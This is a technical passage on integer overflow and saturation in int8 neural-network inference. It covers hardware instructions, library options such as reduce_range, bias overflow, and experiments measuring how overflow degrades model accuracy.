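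Narrower operands make 16-bit tiles more practical. With 4-bit weights and unsigned 8-bit activations, the sum of 128 products can still reach a magnitude of 261,120, about eight times the signed 16-bit maximum. If both operands are 4-bit, the sum reaches at most 15,360 in magnitude and always fits.

A kernel with a 32-bit final accumulator can also contain a 16-bit stage. Chen points to oneDNN, Intel's library of neural-network routines, which on some older x86 processors adds pairs of int8 products in a saturating 16-bit register. If the activations are unsigned, a pair can sum to 2 × 255 × 127 = 64,770, almost twice the register's maximum of 32,767, so the depth limit of 131,071 does not apply to such a kernel.

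Packed arithmetic leaves even less room, because several sums share one register. If software divides a 32-bit register into four 8-bit sums, each can hold values only from −128 to 127. With 3-bit activations from 0 to 7 and weights of −1 or 1, each sum can add up to 18 products with no risk of overflow, since 18 × 7 = 126. Reserving one bit of each sum to catch carries reduces this to nine. Packed kernels therefore have to move their totals into wider registers often or allow some overflow.

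### Sums over a long context

Developers normally fix a layer's depth when they design the model. But attention, the step in which a language model draws on the other tokens in its context, contains a sum that gains terms as the text gets longer. For each token, the model compares a query vector with the key vector of every token it can draw on. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1, which the model uses to calculate a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors.

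Attention scores do not overflow a 32-bit accumulator at any context length, because each is a dot product over the head dimension (the length of the query and key vectors), which is typically 128. With signed 8-bit operands, the largest possible total is 2,097,152, about a thousandth of the 32-bit limit. *Shift-Accumulate Attention* (2026), which replaces these multiplications with bit shifts, calculates a maximum of about 1.04 million for a head dimension of 64.

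The weighted average adds one product per token, so its K is the length of the context. Suppose a kernel stores attention weights as unsigned 8-bit integers, uses one 32-bit accumulator for the whole context, and lets every attention weight reach 255. The data-type bound then shows that the sum cannot overflow for contexts of up to 65,793 tokens. If the attention weights range only from 0 to 127, the limit is 132,104 tokens.

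Current models can exceed the lower limit. *POEM* (2026) runs its attention method on recorded activations from Qwen3-8B at context lengths up to 131,072 tokens (128K). At that length, the worst total with unsigned attention weights is about 4.28 billion, twice what the register can hold. At a million tokens, the worst total would be almost eight times what the register can hold, even with weights in the smaller 0-to-127 range. *POEM* avoids this overflow because it uses int8 only for copies of the queries and keys.

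*IntAttention* (Zhong, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an int8 kernel that runs all of attention in integers on phone-type processors. It avoids this worst case by scaling the attention weights to add up to 255 before multiplying them by the values, so the weights can't all be large at once. Rounding can raise the sum to at most 510, which would take 510 tokens with an exact weight of 0.5, each rounded up to 1. Since the values have magnitudes of at most 127, the l1 bound limits the total to 510 × 127 = 64,770 for a context of any length.

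One sum in *IntAttention* does grow with the context. The kernel divides by this sum to scale the attention weights. Each token adds at most 255 to it, so a signed 32-bit register is safe for about 8.4 million tokens. Zhong and colleagues timed contexts of up to 16K tokens and found no NaN or infinite values in a separate test at 8K. Integer overflow produces neither, so that test could not have detected it, and the arithmetic is better evidence that these sums fit.

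*INT-FlashAttention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the scaling until the end. Its kernel gives the highest-scoring token so far an attention weight of 127 and the others proportionally less. Tokens that tie for the highest score all get 127, so the total could grow with the context. But the kernel splits the context into blocks and adds each block's integer result to a running total that it rescales with floating-point factors, so the integer accumulator covers only one block. For a block of 128 tokens, the largest possible total is about 2.1 million. Even without the split, the largest possible total for the longest context tested, 16K tokens, would have been about an eighth of the 32-bit limit.

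A long context would therefore cause overflow only if the kernel neither scaled the attention weights before the sum nor split the sum into blocks, the context exceeded the limit, and the attention weights were close to their maximum across much of it. The limits of 65,793 and 132,104 tokens are calculated, and none of these papers reports such a failure.

A hardware designer can rule out overflow by limiting K. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (Shashank, 2026) describes an int8 chip design that allows at most 65,535 products in one sum. With signed 8-bit operands, the largest possible total is about 1.07 billion, half of what the chip's 32-bit accumulator can hold. Software would have to split a longer sum into several operations.

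## How processors and inference libraries handle sums that do not fit

Most recent processors and GPUs add int8 products exactly into a 32-bit register, which is large enough for the sums in current layers. Older x86 processors first add the products in pairs in 16 bits, and any sum that doesn't fit saturates. This saturation of an intermediate result, rather than wraparound of the final total, is the best documented overflow in int8 inference on ordinary processors.

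### Pairs of products on older x86 processors

AVX2 and AVX-512 are sets of x86 vector instructions. Neither originally had a single instruction that multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products into 32 bits. Intel's *Nuances of int8 Computations*, from the guide to its oneDNN library, describes the three instructions that oneDNN uses instead:

1. VPMADDUBSW multiplies unsigned 8-bit integers by signed ones and adds neighbouring products in pairs. Each pair has to fit in a signed 16-bit integer, and the instruction saturates any that doesn't.
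2. VPMADDWD adds two of these 16-bit results into an exact 32-bit sum.
3. VPADDD adds that sum to the 32-bit accumulator.

A single product always fits in 16 bits, since its magnitude is at most 255 × 128 = 32,640, but the sum of two products may not. In Intel's example, the activations are 255, 255, 0 and 0, and the weights are 127, 127, 0 and 0. The first two products should sum to 32,385 + 32,385 = 64,770, but the instruction stores 32,767. The other two products are zero, so the accumulator receives about half the correct amount. If the 16-bit result had wrapped, it would have been 64,770 − 65,536 = −766.

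Many pairs of weights can't cause saturation, whatever the input. If the two weights have opposite signs, their products partly cancel. If they have the same sign, even activations of 255 cause saturation only when the weights' magnitudes add up to at least 129. This is the l1 limit of about 128 from the previous section, applied to two weights instead of a whole layer.

Intel could have avoided the problem by converting the inputs to 16 bits before multiplying, but it reports that this would have halved the speed. In a presentation, Intel (2018) reported that the three-instruction sequence has 1.33 times the throughput of 32-bit floating point. By these figures, exact int8 arithmetic would have run at about two-thirds the speed of floating point.

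### Signed activations make saturation easier

VPMADDUBSW needs one unsigned input, but in many networks both the weights and the activations are signed. For these, oneDNN adds 128 to every activation, which moves the range from −128…127 to 0…255. Afterwards it subtracts the excess, which it calls the compensation:

Σ (x_i + 128) · w_i − 128 · Σ w_i = Σ x_i · w_i

This is exact as long as no pair saturates. In Intel's example, two activations and two weights are all 127, so the correct answer is 32,258. Adding 128 raises the activations to 255, which gives the same pair as before.

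| | Exact | Pair saturates at 16 bits | Pair wraps at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the pair | 64,770 | 32,767 | −766 |
| Compensation | −32,512 | −32,512 | −32,512 |
| Result | 32,258 | 255 | −33,278 |

The saturating hardware returns 255 instead of 32,258. The error is 32,003, the same as in the unsigned example, but the returned value is now less than 1% of the correct answer rather than half of it.

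Much smaller activations also cause this error. When both weights are 127, the compensation is always 32,512, so the pair can contribute at most 32,767 − 32,512 = 255. Activations of 2 and 2 should give 508 but instead give 255. A layer with signed inputs can therefore saturate on ordinary activations wherever two large weights of the same sign are adjacent.

Limiting the weights to −64…63 prevents this, because the sum of two products then has a magnitude of at most 2 × 255 × 64 = 32,640. The same limit on the activations does not prevent it, since adding 128 turns 63 into 191, and two products of 191 × 127 add up to 48,514. Intel notes that the only safe range for the activations would be −128 to −1, which would be useless in practice.

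oneDNN doesn't treat all layers alike. For convolutions with two signed inputs on the affected processors, it halves the weights when it prepares the model and scales the result back afterwards, at the cost of a little extra rounding. Its general matrix-multiplication routine does nothing about saturation, and neither does its routine for fully connected layers, which calls it. When the activations are unsigned to begin with, Intel leaves it to the user to choose safe ranges.

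### Processors that add directly into 32 bits

Intel removed the 16-bit step with its Vector Neural Network Instructions (VNNI), which it also markets as DL Boost. These instructions reached Intel's servers with the Cascade Lake generation. One of them, VPDPBUSD, replaces the three-instruction sequence. According to the manual text in *VPDPBUSD*, it multiplies four pairs of 8-bit integers and adds all four products to a 32-bit total. The sum of the four products can reach 130,560 in magnitude, which is too large for 16 bits but uses very little of the 32-bit range.

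The manual specifies plain addition for the 32-bit total, so a total that is too large wraps. A variant, *VPDPBUSDS*, saturates instead. The wrapping version suits oneDNN's method for signed inputs, which still adds 128 on these processors. If the resulting total left the 32-bit range, subtracting the compensation would bring it back after wraparound but not after saturation. With full-range operands, the total could leave that range only in sums of more than 65,793 products.

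Later x86 processors do not need the added 128. ONNX Runtime's *Implementation of AVX-VNNI-INT8 dot product instructions into MLAS GEMM* reports that VNNI instructions on Intel chips from Lunar Lake onward handle every combination of signed and unsigned inputs. Intel's AMX instructions, which multiply small matrices, also accept all four combinations and accumulate in 32 bits, according to *TDPBSSD/TDPBSUD/TDPBUSD/TDPBUUD*.

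The equivalent instruction on Arm processors, which most phones use, is SDOT. Arm defines it as summing four signed products exactly and adding the result to a 32-bit element, with no saturation step, so here too a total that is too large wraps. Some Arm chips lack the instruction, which *SDOT (by element)* lists as optional in versions 8.2 and 8.3 of the architecture and mandatory from 8.4.

On NVIDIA GPUs, the programmer chooses what happens when an integer sum overflows. NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 9.0*, the manual for its GPUs' low-level language, specifies 32-bit accumulators for integer matrix multiplication, which wrap unless the instruction includes the qualifier `.satfinite`, which makes them saturate. NVIDIA's integer examples for the standard instruction all include the qualifier, so a programmer who copies them gets saturation. For the Qwen3 layers that Chen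 measured, both settings would give the same answer, because no input can push those sums past 32 bits.

### FPGAs and microcontrollers

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the designer configures, so its accumulator can have any width. AMD's *Overflow Modes* (2023) documents the options for handling overflow in its tool for turning C++ code into circuits. The default is wraparound, but the designer can choose saturation or a mode that outputs zero when a value doesn't fit.

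A designer who narrows an accumulator to save space without considering overflow gets wraparound by default. Ordinary layer sums are much more likely to wrap in such a design than in the 32-bit accumulators of a PC, phone or GPU.

Some small processors have wide accumulators. According to Microchip's *Saturation And Overflow Modes*, its PIC32A microcontrollers have a 72-bit accumulator format, with 9 bits before the binary point and 63 after it. The programmer can turn saturation on and choose where it takes effect. When saturation occurs, the processor sets a status bit that stays set until the program clears it. A program can therefore compute a whole dot product and then check once whether saturation occurred, which the x86 vector instructions don't allow.

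| Hardware | Sums of a few int8 products | Longer totals that don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| x86 with AVX2 or AVX-512, without VNNI | Pairs can saturate at 16 bits | Wrap at 32 bits |
| x86 with VNNI | Exact | Wrap or saturate at 32 bits, depending on the instruction |
| Arm with SDOT | Exact | Wrap at 32 bits |
| NVIDIA GPU | Exact | Wrap at 32 bits, or saturate with `.satfinite` |
| FPGA (AMD's tool) | Depends on the chosen width | Wrap unless the designer chooses another mode |
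| Microchip PIC32A | Fit in the 72-bit format | Saturate if the programmer turns saturation on |

### Giving up one bit

The usual remedy on older x86 processors is to use only 7 of the 8 bits for the weights. ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's open-source engine for running neural networks, and PyTorch, a library for training them, both call this option `reduce_range`. It limits the weights to −64…63, so the sum of a pair of products cannot saturate, but it also doubles the distance between neighbouring weight values. In the dot product worked out earlier, whose exact answer is 0.61, the weights would become 29, −63 and 12, and the computed answer would change from 0.611 to 0.608.

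On an affected machine, the loss of precision can be well worth it. A PyTorch user who quantised MobileNetV2 posted the results in *How reduce_range affects model performance?*. They cover two ways of measuring the range of the weights:

| Weight scales | Range from minimum and maximum | Range from moving averages |
|---|---|---|
| One per layer | 67.27% | 67.21% |
| One per channel | 42.87% | 43.92% |
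| One per channel, with `reduce_range` | 69.19% | 68.93% |

Separate scales for each channel should have improved accuracy, as they did when Nagel and colleagues converted the same network. Here they lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points until the user reduced the weights' precision by one bit, and then they gave the best results of all. The user didn't name the processor and asked whether overflow was the cause. It very likely was, since coarser weights alone would hardly raise accuracy by 25 points.

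Saturation would also explain why only the per-channel models suffered. With a scale for each channel, every channel has at least one weight near the limit of 127, whereas with one scale for the whole layer, only the channels with the largest weights do, and the others have small integers that rarely cause saturation. This fits the advice in ONNX Runtime's *Quantize ONNX Models* that developers who use per-channel scales on AVX2 and AVX-512 machines will generally need `reduce_range` as well.

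In *Quantized Conv2d op bad output*, another PyTorch user traced the fault to a single layer, the first in the image classifier ResNet-50. The user ran it in true int8 and in simulated quantisation, which has no 16-bit step to saturate. The two outputs disagreed when the weights used their full range, but not with `reduce_range`. A reply confirmed that FBGEMM, the library PyTorch uses for int8 on x86 servers, requires the reduced range and that a kernel without this requirement would be slower.

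The same user found that PyTorch's default settings for FBGEMM shrank the range by less than a whole bit, and a handful of outputs still saturated. The user suspected that the cause was how the defaults choose scales, which is from a histogram of the values rather than their minimum and maximum. Setting `reduce_range` by hand and using the minimum and maximum removed the remaining errors.

### PyTorch's choice of default

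PyTorch's *Quantization Accuracy Debugging* recommends that FBGEMM users turn `reduce_range` off for Intel's Cooper Lake and newer processors, and on for older ones. To choose the right setting, a developer has to know this advice and which processor will run the model.

Cui (2026), in *Add reduce_range to avoid overflow in int8 tensor*, proposed a `reduce_range` option for torchao, PyTorch's newer quantisation library. In April 2026 PyTorch's developers debated whether torchao should choose the range automatically. One reviewer wanted it to do so and print a warning. Another called automatic selection a "footgun" and argued that users should specify the arithmetic themselves. The version PyTorch adopted on 28 April follows the second view, leaving `reduce_range` off by default and providing a function, `should_reduce_range()`, that recommends a setting for the current machine.

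The fixed default makes the same code produce the same integers on every machine. Automatic selection wouldn't have been fully reliable, because it would have depended on the machine that quantises the model. A developer could quantise on a new server, get the full range, and then ship the file to an old laptop where its sums saturate. However, the fixed default gives the full range to anyone who doesn't know about the option, including on processors where it is unsafe. The change's test doesn't cover this case, because it calls `should_reduce_range()` to pick the setting and so tests the reduced range on older processors instead of the default.

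### How ONNX Runtime and OpenVINO detect saturation

The ONNX Runtime documentation describes saturation as a minor problem for most models and recommends looking into it if accuracy drops sharply. Besides `reduce_range`, it suggests making both weights and activations unsigned, a format that ONNX Runtime runs without the saturating instruction.

ONNX Runtime can also make this switch itself, through an option called `session.x64quantprecision`, which is off by default. According to ONNX Runtime's *x86/64 U8S8 Gemm Precision Fix*, it switches when the option is on, the processor has no VNNI, and the layer's fixed weights include values outside −64…63. Because ONNX Runtime checks these conditions when the model runs, it tests the processor in use, which isn't possible with a setting chosen during quantisation.

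In 2025, after some models lost accuracy on AVX2, ONNX Runtime added a way to observe saturation directly. *Add CMake option to enable saturation checker for ConvSymKernelAvx2* describes code that repeats each VPMADDUBSW calculation in 32 bits and logs a warning if the result would not have fitted in 16. The checker covers only one convolution kernel, and developers have to enable it when they compile ONNX Runtime. By default it warns only once per session, so the log doesn't record how often saturation happened.

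Users can detect saturation by running a model on a processor that can saturate and then on one that can't. The main sign is a difference in accuracy of more than 1%, according to *Saturation (overflow) Issue Workaround*, from OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models on its own hardware. The document describes this comparison as the only way to detect the problem, but ONNX Runtime's checker can also detect it. The comparison, however, needs no special software and measures how saturation affects the model's answers.

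OpenVINO's documentation also states that nobody can predict whether saturation will occur, because the processor does most of the work in parallel, which makes the process non-deterministic. Intel's description of the instructions doesn't support this. VPMADDUBSW always adds the same neighbouring products, and the later 32-bit additions are exact, so the order in which parallel units finish doesn't affect the result. The same kernel should therefore give the same integer total for the same input. Saturation is still hard to predict, because a developer would need to know which products the kernel pairs up and what activations the users' inputs will produce.

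OpenVINO also used 7-bit weights to address overflow. By default it applied them only in the first layer, but users could choose to apply them in every layer or in none. OpenVINO has since retired the tool described on that page, but *nncf*, its reference for the replacement tool, still lists an option for the overflow fix.

### One model file, different results

The same int8 model can therefore be less accurate on one processor than on another. OpenVINO published how much accuracy 22 models lost through int8 quantisation on four Intel processors, two of which have VNNI. The two VNNI processors gave identical figures for each model, so the table below has one column for both.

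| Model | VNNI | AVX-512 | AVX2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD MobileNet v1 (object detection) | 0.18 | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| MobileNetV2, TensorFlow version (classification) | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| DeepLab v3 (image segmentation) | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 (classification) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large (question answering) | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.52 |

SSD MobileNet v1 lost 3.06 percentage points on the older processors and almost nothing on the newer ones. It was the only one of the 22 models whose results differed by more than 1 point between processors. OpenVINO doesn't give a cause, but the pattern fits saturation, since most of the differences correspond to whether the processor has VNNI.

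Saturation can't explain every difference. BERT-large did slightly better on AVX2 than on VNNI. In a later edition, OpenVINO's *Model Accuracy*, a smaller BERT model lost 0.11 points on AVX2, 1.15 on VNNI and 0.57 on a GPU. Exact sums can't cause a larger loss, so something else must differ between the machines, such as rounding in the epilogue or the way the software prepares the model. For example, oneDNN halves convolution weights, so the processor multiplies different integers even though the model file is the same.

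The UXL Foundation, which now maintains oneDNN, warns users that int8 behaviour "might slightly vary" with the processor architecture and refers them to Intel's page for details. "Slightly" is accurate for most of OpenVINO's models, but not for a sum of two products that should be 32,258 and comes out as 255.

Testing the int8 file is not always enough for a safety evaluation, because a file that produces exact sums on an evaluator's recent server may produce saturated ones on a customer's older PC. Developers also have to choose the processor before they quantise. ONNX Runtime's 2026 change *docs(quantization): clarify CPU parameter recommendations* replaced contradictory general advice with separate settings for x86 without VNNI, x86 with VNNI, and Arm.

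### Biases that do not fit in 32 bits

A layer's bias can also cause overflow before any products are added. The bias's scale is the product of the activation and weight scales, so if the weights are tiny, the scale is too, and dividing an ordinary bias by it gives a very large integer.

Microsoft's *Prevent int32 quantized bias from clipping by adjusting the weight's scale* gives an example from ONNX Runtime of a convolution with biases of 5 and −4.5, an input scale of 0.5 and a weight scale of 7.843 × 10⁻¹⁰. The bias scale is then about 3.92 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the bias of 5 becomes roughly 12.75 billion, about six times the 32-bit maximum.

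ONNX Runtime at first limited the damage with *Add overflow protection for quantization bias to reduce quantization precision loss*, which clips the integer bias to the nearest end of the 32-bit range. This prevents the bias from wrapping, but the bias of 5 in the example would become 0.84. The clipped bias would also put the accumulator at its maximum, so if a kernel then added even one positive product in wrapping 32-bit arithmetic, the total would turn negative.

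It is better to increase the weight scale until the bias fits. In the example, the scale has to grow about sixfold, so the largest weight integer falls from 127 to about 21. The weights lose precision, but they are so small that they contribute almost nothing next to a bias of 5. Microsoft's change did this for one of ONNX Runtime's two model formats. In 2025, ONNX Runtime's *Fix INT32 bias overflow in QOperator INT8 symmetric quantization* extended it to the other, where it cut the quantisation error in test models from more than 51.4% to about 3%.

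These errors are much larger than those in OpenVINO's comparison. A faster processor wouldn't have prevented them, because the wrong bias was already in the model file. The bounds on the dot product wouldn't have revealed them either, because those bounds cover only the products.

A related fault can appear when ONNX Runtime converts a simulated layer into a true integer one. The integer kernel is correct only if the bias scale equals the input scale times the weight scale, but until 2026 the software checked only that the bias was a 32-bit integer. If a model used a different bias scale, the integer kernel could apply the wrong scale to a bias that the simulated layer handled correctly. ONNX Runtime's *fix(quantization): validate bias scale in QDQ Conv → QLinearConv fusion* limits the conversion to cases where the scales agree to within 1%.

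## What overflow does to a network's answers

A wrapped sum passes through the epilogue, and usually an activation function, before it affects anything else. These steps sometimes remove the error, but they can also turn it into a strong false signal that the next layer uses in all its sums.

### From one sum to the next layer

Once the epilogue has applied the scales, the error in a wrapped sum is, in real units,

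k · 2^P · s_w · s_x

where k is the multiple of 2^P by which the register is off, usually 1 or −1. If one integer step is worth 0.0002, a 16-bit accumulator that wraps once is wrong by 13.1, whether the sum was too large by 1 or by 10,000.

A positive sum changes sign if it is above the register's maximum but less than 2^P. In 16 bits, this covers every sum from 32,768 to 65,535. The sign matters because many networks follow each layer with ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A sum of 40,000 wraps to −25,536, which ReLU replaces with 0, so the next layer receives the same value as if the neuron had detected nothing.

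Wrapping can also make ReLU output a large positive value when it should output 0. For example, a total of −40,000 wraps to 25,536, which ReLU passes on unchanged. Saturation causes no error here, because the register stops at −32,768 and ReLU still gives 0.

In the networks that Ni and colleagues tested, batch normalisation comes between the sum and ReLU. It shifts and rescales each value by constants that stay fixed after training. The cut-off is therefore not always at a sum of zero, and ReLU may delete a positive wrapped sum or keep a negative one.

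If the next layer takes 8-bit inputs, clamping limits the error in each input to 255 steps. But every neuron in a fully connected layer uses every input, so one wrapped sum can change all of that layer's outputs. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, so losing a signal to ReLU doesn't affect its output if one of the neighbours was larger anyway, but a false signal larger than its neighbours passes through.

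### A single wrap that reverses a decision

Suppose a small filter labels messages as harmful or harmless. Two neurons, A and B, receive the same three activations. A responds to signs of harm and B to signs that a message is harmless. After ReLU, the output layer subtracts B's output from A's, and the filter labels the message harmful if the result is positive.

| | Scale | Real values | Integers |
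|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.02 | 2.413, 1.996, 2.207 | 121, 100, 110 |
| Weights of A | 0.01 | 1.204, 0.953, 1.118 | 120, 95, 112 |
| Weights of B | 0.01 | 0.704, 0.318, 0.253 | 70, 32, 25 |

Neuron A's products are 14,520, 9,500 and 12,320, which add up to 36,340. This is more than a signed 16-bit register can hold, so the total wraps to −29,196. Neuron B's total is 14,420, which fits. Each integer step represents 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. The next table converts the totals to real values, omitting the rounding to 8 bits between layers.

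| Arithmetic | A before ReLU | A after ReLU | B | A − B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 7.275 | 7.275 | 2.892 | 4.383 | Harmful |
| int8, 32-bit accumulator | 7.268 | 7.268 | 2.884 | 4.384 | Harmful |
| int8, 16-bit, saturating | 6.553 | 6.553 | 2.884 | 3.669 | Harmful |
| int8, 16-bit, wrapping | −5.839 | 0 | 2.884 | −2.884 | Harmless |

Rounding changes neuron A's value by 0.007. Saturation lowers it by a further 0.715, about a hundred times as much, but the label stays the same. Wraparound lowers it by 13.107, and the filter labels the message harmless because the evidence of harm produced a value too large for the register to hold.

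If every activation is 10% smaller, neuron A's total is 32,718, which is 49 below the register's maximum, so the filter gives the right label even with wraparound arithmetic. The filter therefore catches weaker signs of harm but misses stronger ones, and a test set containing only messages with weaker signs would not reveal the fault.

Saturation can do more harm than wraparound. Suppose the last layer produces totals of 40,000 for the correct class and 35,000 for another, with the same scales and no ReLU afterwards. Saturation turns both into 32,767, so the classes tie. Wraparound gives −25,536 and −30,536, so the correct class still has the higher total, because both are wrong by the same amount. Wraparound reverses such a comparison when only one total wraps.

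### Experiments with frequent overflow

Sums in ordinary int8 layers fit in 32 bits, so researchers have to use a narrower accumulator to study overflow. Ni and colleagues used a small image classifier, VGG-7, with 1-bit weights. They trained it with standard precision on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, then ran it with 8-bit accumulators.

| Activations | Neurons that overflow | Accuracy, 32-bit accumulator | Accuracy, 8-bit accumulator |
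|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit | 10.84% | 91.08% | 10.06% |
| 2-bit | 1.72% | 88.46% | 44.04% |

The accuracy with 32-bit accumulators already includes the loss from rounding the weights and activations, so the further drop with 8-bit accumulators comes from overflow. With 3-bit activations, the network does no better than guessing. The finer activations improve accuracy when the accumulator is wide enough, but they also produce larger integer sums, and in an 8-bit accumulator the harm from those sums outweighs the benefit of the extra precision.

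An overflow rate of 1.72% sounds low, but in a layer with 10,000 neurons it means about 172 wrong values for every image. The damage also depends on whether the network has adapted to overflow. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the network with a penalty on sums that were too large, and the results varied with the strength of the penalty:

| Neurons that overflow after fine-tuning | Accuracy, 8-bit accumulator |
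|---|---|
| 5.91% | 64.69% |
| 0.35% | 88.94% |
| 0.06% | 90.26% |
| 0.03% | 90.20% |

The fine-tuned network was more accurate than the original, even though 5.91% of its neurons overflowed, compared with 1.72% in the original. The overflow rate alone therefore doesn't predict accuracy. Once the rate fell below 0.1%, accuracy was within about one percentage point of the 91.30% that a similar network reached with 32-bit accumulators.

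These networks are small and their registers are very narrow, but overflow can also be frequent with 8-bit weights and activations if the hardware has only 16 bits for the sum. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells, often support only narrow integers. In *Bridging Quantized Artificial Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Hardware*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to run an image classifier, Tiny-VGG, on this kind of hardware. Many sums in the classifier's first fully connected layer did not fit in 16 bits, and accuracy on ImageNet was below 2% until the researchers rescaled the sums to fit.

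### Wraparound and saturation on the same classifier

Colbert and colleagues compared the two overflow rules on the one-layer digit classifier from their addition-order experiment. With a 32-bit accumulator, the classifier labelled 91.5% of the test images correctly. Their data-type bound gives 19 bits as the safe width for its 784 products, but they set the maximum of a 1-bit input to 2 to simplify the derivation. With the true maximum of 1, the largest possible total is 784 × 128 = 100,352, which fits in 18 bits.

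They then narrowed the accumulator, down to 10 bits, and measured the number of overflows per dot product, the average error in the class scores and the accuracy. As the accumulator narrowed, overflows increased roughly exponentially, score errors grew and accuracy fell. Saturation reduced the loss of accuracy but did not prevent it. At very narrow widths, a version of the classifier retrained to avoid overflow did much better than the original under either rule. So a narrow accumulator can still support a useful classifier, and most of the original's loss came from overflow.

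The number of overflows per dot product is a poor measure of damage under wraparound, because it includes transient overflows. The classifier is also an unusually direct test, because its sums are the class scores and no later layer can reduce or spread an error before the decision.

### Wrapping the stored activations

Hamadouche and Hussain studied a small four-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It classified handwritten digits, with 10,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. They stored its values in fixed-point format, in which an integer stands for a multiple of a power of two, and let any value that didn't fit wrap around. They quantised some models after ordinary training and trained others further with the wrapping in place. The table gives averages over three runs.

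| Model | Width | Activations that overflow | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 32-bit floating point | 0 | 89.15% |
| Quantised after training | 6 bits | 0.83% | 64.65% |
| Quantised after training | 8 bits | 0.80% | 74.77% |
| Quantised after training | 12 bits | 0.79% | 75.37% |
| Trained with wrapping | 6 bits | 11.72% | 11.60% |
| Trained with wrapping | 8 bits | 13.92% | 10.88% |
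| Trained with wrapping | 12 bits | 13.64% | 9.87% |

The models trained with wrapping stayed near chance accuracy (10%) at every width from 6 to 16 bits. Extra bits didn't help because they only made the step between activation values smaller, from 1/8 at 6 bits to 1/8192 at 16. Activations always have one sign bit and two bits for the whole-number part, so they can only range from −4 to just under 4, and a value such as 4.1 overflows even at 16 bits.

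Hamadouche and Hussain attribute the collapse to wrapping that corrupts the network's internal values. The difference between the two groups suggests that the training procedure made this much worse. The procedure adjusts the weights as if a small increase in a value always produced an equal increase in its quantised version. At the edge of the range, a small increase instead sends the quantised version to the opposite end. Ni and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained a network with plain wraparound, and they attributed it to this jump.

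Retraining a network without correcting overflows can lower or raise its accuracy. When de Bruin and colleagues retrained AlexNet, an older image classifier, this way with 16-bit accumulators, its accuracy fell from 53.6% to 0.1%. The same retraining with 12-bit accumulators raised the accuracy of another classifier, All-CNN-C, from 81.1% to 86.4%.

The results for models quantised after training are more informative for a developer who converts a finished model. At 12 bits, with less than 1% of activations overflowing, the transformer lost about 14 percentage points of accuracy. Rounding probably explains little of this loss, since the steps at 12 bits are very fine and accuracy hardly improved between 8 and 12 bits. When Hamadouche and Hussain limited the size of the internal values, overflow fell to 0.04% and accuracy rose to 84.02%.

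Coarse quantisation can also reduce a network's accuracy to chance. At 4 bits, the model quantised after training scored 11.35% with no activation overflow. The steps were so large (0.5 for activations) that the internal values lost most of their information.

In this experiment, activations overflowed when the network stored them. Hamadouche and Hussain did not model a narrow accumulator. Ordinary int8 inference clamps activations at this point, so they saturate instead of wrapping. The results apply to fixed-point hardware that wraps stored values, and they show how much harm wrapping can do inside a transformer. They don't show that an int8 language model with 32-bit accumulators would fail this way.

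### Rare overflow

Frequent overflow is easy to notice, since a classifier whose accuracy drops from 91% to 10% will fail any accuracy test run on the integer model. The same test can miss rare overflow, particularly if the overflow happens only on unusual inputs.

Suppose one input in 2,000 makes a sum wrap and the network then gives a wrong answer. Average accuracy falls by at most 0.05 percentage points, too little to stand out from the small changes quantisation causes anyway. A random sample of 200 inputs would contain none of these inputs about nine times out of ten. If the inputs that cause overflow are of a kind missing from the test set, even a very large test set will not include them.

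In *Accelerating Neural Network Inference by Overflow Aware Quantization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks to keep their sums within 16 bits. They still found some overflows on test data, usually a few tens, but the outputs seemed correct. To see how much overflow a network could tolerate, they inserted overflow errors by hand into the outputs of chosen layers.

In MobileNet-v1, an image classifier, a 0.05% overflow rate in any one layer had no effect on overall accuracy. With errors in all layers at once, accuracy fell slowly as the rate rose. An object detector was much more fragile in its last layers, where a rate of only 0.01% made it unusable, though it tolerated errors in other layers well. The last layers produce the positions of the boxes around objects and the scores for what each box contains, so no later layer can compensate for an error.

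De Bruin and colleagues also found that layers differ in how much overflow they tolerate. They narrowed the accumulator of one layer at a time and looked for the smallest range that kept accuracy above 99% of its original level. In All-CNN-C's first layer, they could go three bits below the width they had estimated from sample images. In the last layer of LeNet5, the small digit classifier, they couldn't remove even one bit under wraparound. They used only 200 images for this test, so a layer could pass with about two additional wrong answers. The test is reasonable for finding where accuracy collapses, but it would probably miss failures that affect one input in thousands.

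Overflow rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers count different things. *High Throughput Matrix-Matrix Multiplication between Asymmetric Bit-Width Operands* (2020) measured overflow in ResNet-18 with 8-bit activations, 4-bit weights and 16-bit accumulators, and describes a rate of 0.05% as "very rare". That rate is the share of additions that overflow, whereas Ni and colleagues counted neurons. At 0.05%, a sum of 2,000 products would contain one overflow on average. But the overflows may be concentrated in a few sums, and some will cancel out under wraparound, so we can't tell from this rate how many neurons end up with a wrong total.

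None of these experiments measures rare accumulator overflow caused by unusual inputs. Xie and colleagues chose where to insert their errors, so they couldn't learn which inputs would naturally cause overflow, or whether mistakes on those inputs would matter more. Individual answers may also have changed even though average accuracy didn't.

The closest evidence comes from encrypted neural networks, which let a server process data without being able to read it. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) studies an encryption scheme that doesn't support ordinary activation functions. Developers replace these functions with polynomials that are accurate only within a chosen range. They usually set the range by running sample inputs, much as in calibration. Outside it, the polynomials grow rapidly, and the numbers can exceed the scheme's limit and wrap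 around, which ruins the output.

Kern and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to set the ranges for the values in a digit classifier. The classifier's accuracy on MNIST was 97.80%, the same as that of a version they had built so that no value could go out of range. They then tested the classifier on digits from another collection, USPS, without altering the images. At least one value went out of range on 5.18% of the USPS images, even though the task and image format were the same and there had been no sign of a problem in the MNIST accuracy.

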